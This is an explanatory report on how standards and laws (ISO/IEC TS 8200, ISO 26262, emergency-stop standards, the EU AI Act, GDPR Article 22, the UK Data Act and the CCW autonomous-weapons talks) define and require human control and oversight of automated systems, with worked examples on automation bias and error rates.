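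TS 8200 calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. Stopping a warehouse robot doesn't fully solve this. If the robot has stopped in front of a fire exit and its radio has failed, nobody can move it remotely, so people nearby need a way to release the brakes and push it aside. TS 8200 also warns that people cannot always reverse the side effects of a change of state. For example, restoring the connection does not repair a shelf the robot has knocked over.

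### Testing the handover

Verification checks whether engineers built what they specified, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in use. Verifying the robot would include cutting the connection in each of the four states, checking that the robot stops, and measuring how long it takes to stop, including when twenty robots request help at once. Validation would need the warehouse's ordinary operators, tired and partway through a shift, because the engineers who designed the screen already know where to look.

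TS 8200 lists three minimum requirements for effective control. The system must be controllable for the purpose with acceptable side effects, the controller must use the right span of control, and the control must work as intended. An operator who stops the wrong robot fails to exercise effective control, even if the stop command works. An engineer who tests robots one at a time would miss this failure. TS 8200 also has a heading for "retrospective validation", and the warehouse could do something of this kind by comparing its records of real handovers with what the designers expected.

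*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give designers too little guidance on how people and AI should interact. This criticism seems to apply to TS 8200, because an engineer could give the robot every state and control point it needs and still leave the operator with a screen that takes two minutes to understand.

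### In a car, controllability means something else

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, uses "controllability" to mean people's ability to avoid harm after something goes wrong. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition based on the driver's timely reactions. The standard can also count the reactions of other people, such as a pedestrian who steps out of the way. It sorts faults into four controllability classes.

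| Class | How many people would normally avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone |
| C1 | At least 99% |
| C2 | Between 90% and 99% |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injury and how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would matter. The result is a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For a fault that could kill someone in a situation that drivers meet on almost every trip, engineers must meet level D if the fault is C3, level C if it is C2, and level B if it is C1.

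The standard thus lets manufacturers set less strict safety requirements for a component if they expect drivers to react well. If engineers overestimate drivers, they will build the component to requirements that are too weak. Boeing made a similar mistake about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

A fault's controllability class also depends on how much time drivers have. On the log-normal curve for older drivers who had been reading, about 71% would take over within 5 seconds, 96% within 8 and just over 99% within 11. If taking over were enough to avoid the harm, a fault would be C3 if it left these drivers 5 seconds, C2 if it left them 8 and C1 if it left them 11. Fewer would actually avoid it, because some drivers take over in time and then steer badly.

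Proving a class by experiment takes many drivers. By the same calculation as for the clerk's seeded errors, 29 drivers in a row would have to avoid the harm to support a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 99% would take about 300 in a row, far more drivers than most of the takeover experiments used. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on judgement to separate C1 from C2, even though the boundary looks precise.

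In a driverless car, there is no driver whose reactions could earn credit. Shinde and colleagues propose grading the car's fallback instead, on a scale from T0 to T3. They would measure how often the car reaches a safe state within the time available after a fault, and assign the class from the lower end of the confidence interval, so that a few lucky tests can't earn a good grade. They also compare the fallback that a manufacturer designed with the one the car can achieve in a particular place:

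ΔT = achievable class − designed class

A lorry with a reliable system for pulling onto the hard shoulder is classed as T1. In a tunnel with no shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which may be classed as T2. The gap between the two classes is 1, so the manufacturer has to qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry out of such tunnels. If stopping there would unacceptably endanger other traffic, the class is T3, the gap is 2, and the claim is invalid for that tunnel.

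Three of the six researchers work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck that develops driverless lorries. Their scale is only a proposal, and it does not specify the success rate each class should require. Its best feature is that manufacturers would have to state where their fallback works, which a single success rate would not show.

### The emergency stop

ISO 13850 covers a much simpler kind of control, the emergency stop on machinery, which is normally a red button on a yellow background. A single human action triggers it, it overrides the machine's other functions, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The person pressing it doesn't need to know the machine's state or take over its task, so even a frightened bystander who couldn't be expected to steer the warehouse robot can use it.

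Machinery standards define three types of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For a robot carrying a tall, heavy shelf, the smoother category 1 stop may be safer, because an abrupt halt could throw the shelf onto the person who pressed the button.

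Unlike TS 8200, machinery standards give figures for how reliable the control must be. A presentation from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2022), the parent of the AI committee, lists minimum levels for autonomous machines in commercial buildings. For any machine heavier than 20 kg, taller than 50 cm or faster than 3 km/h, the emergency switch-off must meet performance level c and the controlled stop must meet level d. In ISO 13849-1, level c means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d means fewer than one. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the stop unable to work, even if nobody needs it at the time.

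If the warehouse runs 100 robots for 5,000 hours a year each, they run for 500,000 robot-hours a year in total. At the limit for level c, one or two of the emergency switches would fail each year, so the warehouse should test them regularly. These figures cover only the equipment, not whether anyone will reach the button in time.

Even when the button works, stopping may be the wrong thing to do. A robot that halts on a ramp may roll if its brakes depend on power. One that halts on someone's foot keeps them trapped until someone moves it. In a chemical plant, stopping a cooling pump can cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent. The designers of an emergency stop therefore have to determine whether the resulting state is acceptable, a question TS 8200 raises about any change of state.

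### Over-reliance and missing control as sources of risk

Few of these documents call the absence of a human a hazard. TS 8200 comes closest. In a passage about systems that people control, it says that "human-in-the-loop mechanisms are applied to prevent hazards", which treats the human as a safeguard, as a safety engineer would. In its introduction, it says only that unwanted consequences are possible if an AI system decides or acts without any external intervention, control or oversight.

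The wording became milder and broader during drafting. An earlier ISO/IEC statement of purpose referred to "unpredictable hazards" for users and to the consequences of letting a system take wrong decisions without oversight. The published introduction refers to risks instead of hazards and drops the word "wrong". The broader wording makes sense because decisions that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as when a bank's software blocks every payment in a town on the same afternoon.

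According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), the 2020 ISO/IEC report TR 24028 surveys threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them, and lists controllability, transparency and explainability among the ways to establish trust. TS 8200 cites TR 24028 for the idea that a system can achieve controllability by giving an operator mechanisms to take over.

But more trust can make people less safe, because those who know that a system has an override may watch it less carefully, and the override protects them only if they notice when to use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement* uses the term "over-trust" for trust that exceeds a system's reliability. It suggests that people can correct their trust by intervening, since adjusting a system and seeing what happens makes them think critically about it. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn how a plant behaves by acting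 on it. But the paper also aims to spare users from intervening routinely, which would give them less of the experience it recommends.

Standards documents use the word "control" in different senses. TS 8200 explains that TR 5469, an ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, uses it both for reducing risk and for operating equipment. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, uses it for an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities. A company that runs an annual training course on over-reliance could therefore truthfully report that it has "controls" against it, even if nobody can stop the company's machine.

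In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find a similar confusion between control and oversight in American, European and international texts. They propose using "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, taken before or while a system acts, and "oversight" for governance or later review, which detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to do better. At the bank, the analyst who can cancel a payment during the ten-minute hold has control, and the manager who reads the monthly totals has oversight. They note that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control, so the manager can protect next month's customers only by getting someone to change the software.

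They admit that the line between oversight and control can depend on how an organisation describes itself. For example, if a worker removes faulty products at the end of an automated production line, the factory can call this oversight of the line, or control within a larger system that includes the worker. They would let the factory choose, as long as it documents what the worker is supposed to achieve and how.

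ISO/IEC is also writing guidance specifically on people who supervise AI. The draft of ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) summarises a short account of human control in another ISO/IEC report, TR 24368. According to that account, the purpose of human control is to keep important decisions subject to human review. This involves having a qualified person in the loop, for instance to authorise automated decisions. It also involves judging critically how and when to delegate decisions to AI, long before the first case reaches a reviewer.

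### NIST's approach

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations to aim at. One outcome is that an organisation defines who does what when people and AI work together. Another is that it has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and people responsible for using those mechanisms. The three verbs correspond roughly to overriding a system, taking it out of use and stopping it.

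NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists "human-AI configuration" as one of twelve risks. The term covers automation bias and over-reliance, but also algorithm aversion, emotional attachment to a system and the habit of treating it as a person. Grouping over-reliance with aversion is useful in practice because a bank that trains its clerks to distrust the software may reduce over-reliance but increase aversion, so it should measure both.

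In early 2026, NIST asked for public comment on how to secure AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. It also announced an initiative to develop standards for them. Neither step set a rule for when a person must be able to interrupt an agent.

### What the documents can require

Most of these documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires their use. Some contain no requirements. ISO's technical reports only provide information, and TS 8200 describes itself as primarily guidance. European standards bodies are drafting a separate text on human oversight, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), partly to provide the more specific standard needed for the EU's AI law.

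Organisations can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The standard has 38 controls and requires organisations to assess how a system affects people where the potential impact is high. But the certificate applies to the organisation's management system, so it can show that a bank has a procedure for supervising its fraud software without showing that the clerks catch more errors than they add.

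The lack of numbers in TS 8200 is defensible because the standard applies to every kind of organisation and automated AI system, and no single time limit would suit both a warehouse robot and a credit application. Standards for one kind of machine can be more exact, as ISO 26262 and the UN's ten-second rule for cars show. The weakness of a general standard is that a supplier can choose its own definition of "reasonable" and then meet it.

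A buyer can prevent this by putting a number in the contract. The warehouse could require that the operator has control within 40 seconds in at least 99% of transfers, and that the robot stays still whenever a transfer fails. Supporting the 99% figure would take about 300 successful trials. At 110 seconds each, these would take just over nine hours and cost less than £200 in operator time at £20 an hour. The supplier would also have to run some of the trials with the connection failing and several robots asking for help at once.

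## What does the law require of human overseers?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who supplies or uses certain AI systems in the EU. It imposes duties on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, but almost none on the overseers themselves.

The oversight rules cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud, so the rules don't cover the bank's fraud software. Suppose instead that the bank is British, has a branch in Germany, and buys software to assess loan applications in both countries. The software recommends refusing 10,000 applications a year, and a clerk has to confirm each refusal.

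### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks covered include those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a clerk confirms refusals without reading them, that is arguably a foreseeable misuse, given how often experiments have produced that behaviour.

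The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could design a screen that hides the software's recommendation until the clerk has entered a provisional view, or instruct the bank to give each clerk no more than 50 cases a day. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 then lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do.

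| Ability | What it could mean for the loan clerk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the supplier trained it mostly on salaried people, so its scores for the self-employed are unreliable. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a recommended refusal makes her less likely to look for evidence against it. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 40 means a 40% chance of repayment or something else. |
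| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant the loan, even after the bank has sent a refusal. |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can suspend it, and applications then wait for staff instead of ending in refusal. |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the clerk might not need a stop button if a colleague has one. The list covers knowledge and authority but doesn't mention time. A clerk with all five abilities and 30 seconds per file would still have little control, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed.

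Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both, but the figure could be close to 20% if the same blurred photograph misleads both reviewers. Skitka found that pairs of students noticed no more of the aid's omissions than students working alone, which is a reason not to assume the lower figure.

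The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to someone's arrest or detention, so this exception can remove the second reviewer where a mistake would be most serious.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The bank has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The word "support" is probably the best basis for arguing that the bank must give its clerk enough time. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. Because the software assesses credit, a separate article requires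 the bank to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment must cover how oversight will work.

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act sets no fine for a clerk who misses an error. That makes it harder for a bank to treat her as the only person at fault, although the bank could still discipline her under her employment contract.

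### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include credit assessment, recruitment and law enforcement;
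- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The law's core requirements stayed the same when its dates changed, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A bank that installs loan software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the oversight duties for years. Mondaq also describes it as unclear whether the dates for public authorities have moved. The Act's requirements will apply to cars, aircraft and trains mainly through the separate laws for those vehicles.

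### The unfinished European standard

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards that would explain how to meet them were late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has checked a European standard against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply. This presumption is especially useful to providers of credit software, because they assess their own compliance.

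CEN and CENELEC are the two European standards organisations responsible. An early project record from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, listed human oversight, logging and transparency under one document. Oversight later became a separate document, prEN 18229-3. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts for the Act, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation has a positive result. When the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next edition, so a critic who wanted a stricter test for automation bias might not get it into the first edition.

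The German version of the oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out in August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. Its table of contents lists clauses that fill some of the gaps in Article 14, covering how quickly a person has to react, overload, and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. It divides oversight measures into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also lists a clause on keeping reviewers independent of one another in biometric identification.

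The draft standard covers automation bias in less than a page, under the headings of awareness and testing. Testing could matter more because it could give regulators something to measure. But BSI describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI on the market or put it into service, so it may do little to govern how a bank staffs its reviews.

The Commission has cited its first standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026. Providers can therefore use a recognised standard to show that they manage quality properly, but not yet to show that they meet the human oversight requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a cited standard does.

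The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, has called for more openness about how these organisations write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because their choices about testing will partly determine what "effective" oversight means.

### The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

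Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

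Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI. Robodebt's income averaging was a rule that people wrote, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the AI Act, but Article 22 could still apply to it.

Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations preparing for the AI Act take cues from the GDPR. The comparison is useful, but a human reviewer has a different legal effect under each law. The AI Act requires human oversight as a safeguard, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement in a decision can remove the affected person's right to the safeguards for automated decisions. The bank could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by hiring a clerk to click "confirm".

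European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without actual influence on it. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

### The SCHUFA judgment

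In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only a general description and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided what to do with it.

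The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges worried that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation under the rules for automated decisions, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody has objected.

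The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign it. But the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, or how carefully a clerk must check a file for her review to count.

The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that EU governments have since agreed on their position on the wider package of data protection changes.

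### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

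The new statutory test is roughly the same as the one in the earlier European guidelines, but failing it has milder consequences than in the EU. British organisations can now generally make significant decisions without a human, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

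### One clerk under three laws

Suppose the loan clerk confirms 9,900 of the 10,000 recommended refusals and reverses the other 100. Confirming 99% of the refusals suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because the rate doesn't show whether the clerk reversed the right ones. If 200 of the refusals were wrong, for instance because the software had confused two people with the same name, a clerk who reversed 100 of those 200 would have caught half of the errors. A clerk who reversed 100 files at random would have the same confirmation rate but would have caught only about two.

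An investigator could distinguish them by re-examining the 100 reversals. The time spent is another clue. At ten minutes each, 10,000 files take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. If the records show that the clerk finished them all in 83 hours, she averaged 30 seconds per file.

| Law | What a regulator would ask | If the clerk has no real influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 (Germany) | Did the provider make effective oversight possible, and did the bank assign someone with competence, training, authority and support? | The provider or the bank may have breached its duties. |
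| GDPR, Article 22 (Germany) | Did the clerk actually influence the refusal? | The refusal is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Was the clerk's involvement meaningful, given how far the refusal relied on profiling? | The refusal is generally lawful if the bank provides the safeguards. |

Under the AI Act, the regulator would first examine the software and how the clerk's job is set up. It could check whether the screen shows why the software recommended a refusal, whether the supplier disclosed the software's weakness with self-employed applicants, and whether the clerk loses a bonus for reversing too many decisions. The bank could fail this inspection even if every refusal was correct.

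The GDPR and the British law concern the decision about a particular applicant. If the clerk looked only at the score, a regulator would have good grounds to treat the refusal as automated, even though her name is on it. The German applicant could then challenge the bank's right to use the process, while the British one would mostly be entitled to a proper review. If an outside agency supplied the score, the SCHUFA judgment could also make that agency answerable in Germany.

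If the clerk considered the whole file, neither applicant could rely on the special safeguards for automated decisions, even if her decision was wrong. The AI Act partly fills this gap in Germany by giving people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. None of the three laws specifies how many wrong refusals a reviewer must catch.

### Can the law require awareness?

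The most contested part of Article 14 is the requirement to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. It argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that regulators will find awareness hard to enforce. If the clerk attended a training course and still confirms every refusal, it is unclear whether the provider, the bank or anyone else has broken the law.

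The experiments support this criticism. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning knew the right procedure, and the professionals in the European Commission's own experiment followed a discriminatory model despite a warning. The EDPS lists the belief that automation does not influence human judgement as a flawed assumption about oversight, but teaching the clerk that this belief is false doesn't stop the software from influencing her.

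Awareness is also difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limitations well enough. A checklist can easily confirm that an overseer took a training course, but it reveals little about how she makes decisions. Experiments reveal more, but they take more work and may need repeating when the software or workload changes.

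Defenders of the law can reply that awareness is only one of its requirements. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the bank must assign that oversight to competent people who have authority and support. On this reading, a provider that knows its screen encourages clerks to agree with the system can't comply just by adding a warning to the manual. This seems the better reading, because the word "effectively" would otherwise add very little. But regulators and courts have yet to adopt it, and Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the bank to measure how well its reviewers perform.

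Laux and Ruschemeier want the European standards to draw on research into automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. A useful test of this bias would compare bank clerks who see a wrong recommendation with clerks who see none. Suppose each group reviews 60 applications that the bank should accept. Clerks without a recommendation wrongly refuse 15, while those who see a recommended refusal wrongly refuse 39. The software's advice has added 24 wrong refusals, or 40 percentage points. A training course that leaves that gap unchanged has not made applicants any safer, though it may have made clerks more aware of the bias.

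The provider could run this test on its screen before selling the software, but only the bank can repeat it with its own clerks, under its own quotas and at the end of a working day.

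## How is human control written into rules for autonomous weapons?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so governments are negotiating rules for autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has protocols that restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

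From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked on a text. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if it only destroys objects. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, and a drone is not autonomous if a remote operator decides on targets and force.

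Suppose a commander sends out a drone to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and attack anything its software identifies as a tank. She has chosen the place, time and type of target, but she doesn't know which vehicle the drone will hit, or when. According to the Red Cross, the defining feature of autonomous weapons is that the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, because its surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strike (ICRC, 2026).

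The commander's staff are on the loop if they can follow the drone and call it off, and out of the loop once it flies beyond radio contact. Either way, nobody approves the individual strike, so most of her control lies in what she decides before launch. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory involvement.

The definition's wording matters because the rules apply only to weapons that meet it. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2025), the group's provisional wording of November 2024 covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The December 2025 draft dropped "and/or", which made it less clear whether a weapon counts if people identify a convoy and the weapon selects which lorry to hit.

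On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, the chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that a weapon meets the definition if it can do the three tasks, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the people planning the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon chooses its targets. A weapon that can attack only a convoy its users have identified therefore appears to fall outside the definition, while the tank-hunting drone falls inside it.

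### Limits set before launch

The December draft bans the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it.

One measure restricts the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Suppose the drone sees 20 new civilian vehicles an hour in each square kilometre and its software mistakes one in 2,000 of them for a tank. Over the whole mission, the expected number of mistakes is

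20 × 100 × 2 × (1 / 2,000) = 2

If the commander cuts the search to 10 square kilometres and half an hour, it is

20 × 10 × 0.5 × (1 / 2,000) = 0.05

The same software is now 40 times less likely to produce a mistaken attack. A limit on the number of engagements protects people even if the estimated error rate is wrong. If dust makes the software misidentify one vehicle in 20, the smaller search would produce about five false targets, but a drone limited to one engagement could attack only one of them.

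On a short mission, the commander's information is also more likely to still be true. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. A drone launched against the bus in the morning could hit it in the afternoon, when it has become a civilian object again. The December draft therefore also confines these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Aegis crews impose limits of this kind when they write rules for which objects the ship may engage.

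Another measure requires a responsible chain of command and control in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics. This would do little good if the human misunderstood the weapon, as the bank's head of fraud misunderstood the system there. The draft also calls for realistic testing, interfaces that people can understand, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed these provisions, and its *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control.

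The weapon must also be unable to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Otherwise the drone might carry out a different mission from the one the commander approved. If it learned in flight that lorries often travel with tanks and started attacking lorries, the change would plainly be significant, but flying lower to see under a cloud probably would not be. Türkiye stated in September that it reads the equivalent measure as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person has already authorised.

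The draft calls for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Either is enough, so a drone with no radio that destroys itself after two hours would satisfy the measure, even though nobody could call it back if the tanks withdrew and a column of refugees took the same road.

Under the draft, states should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". When nobody approves individual targets, the bias can still affect a planner who accepts the search area that software recommends, or an officer who sees the drone circling a farm and assumes it has a good reason. The draft has no test for the bias, so an army could try to meet the requirement with a training course. Critics have found the same weakness in the EU's Article 14.

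### What changed before adoption

In July 2026, the chair circulated a longer draft that kept most of these measures and added a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and warned against losing the detail in the control measures.

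The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the September session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table compares the December draft with descriptions of the final report by the chair, Türkiye and Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
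| Law that control serves | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrower: the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States refrain from it | Removed |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent, but added by July 2026 | Removed |
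| Changes to mission parameters | Human intervention needed for significant ones | Measure kept |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Measures kept |

Human Rights Watch attributes the cuts to states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. It also says the report covers only humanitarian law. The chair's summary uses a slightly broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include other rules that apply in war. The difference matters to countries such as Bangladesh, which wanted the text to leave room for human rights law and international criminal law.

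The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and left the subject for future negotiations. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened duties states already had, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand were among the countries that regretted the removal. Chile also complained that the new draft no longer gave explainability the same status as the other three properties, according to a United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. None of the four properties remained in the report when the group adopted it.

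Removing design and development seems the most serious of these cuts. If people control an autonomous weapon mainly through decisions made before launch, many of those decisions belong to the engineers who determine which limits a commander can set. But the chair told delegates that the report still contained measures for various stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

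### Two words change places

The word "human" applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only to judgement in "control and human judgement". Under the second wording, a boundary programmed into the drone could count as control even if nobody is supervising the flight. Britain supported the change to that wording partly for this reason, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier in the same week. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law.

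Israel disliked the old phrase because it could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. Greece preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. Neither phrase contains the word "meaningful", although campaigners still use it. One event held alongside the talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Singapore objected to Ireland's separate proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Incoming missiles can arrive within seconds, and the Singaporean delegate doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully that quickly. This is a good objection to requiring continuous control of every weapon, but it is much weaker for a drone that searches for two hours, because an officer has plenty of time to call it off.

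Whether the measures are compulsory probably matters more than the order of the words. The Red Cross argued that every measure is necessary and only the details should vary. Its delegate pointed out that the measures were already general, with no maximum area or duration. Canada, which spoke next, told the group that the measures should depend on context and did not regard them as obligations that all apply together. On Canada's reading, an army might argue that a chain of command and a self-destruct timer were enough, and set no limit on the area.

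### The American formula

American policy avoids the word "control". The 25 January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that the UN group's definition of these weapons is similar to the directive's. Sari (2026), a legal paper from the University of Exeter, adds that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

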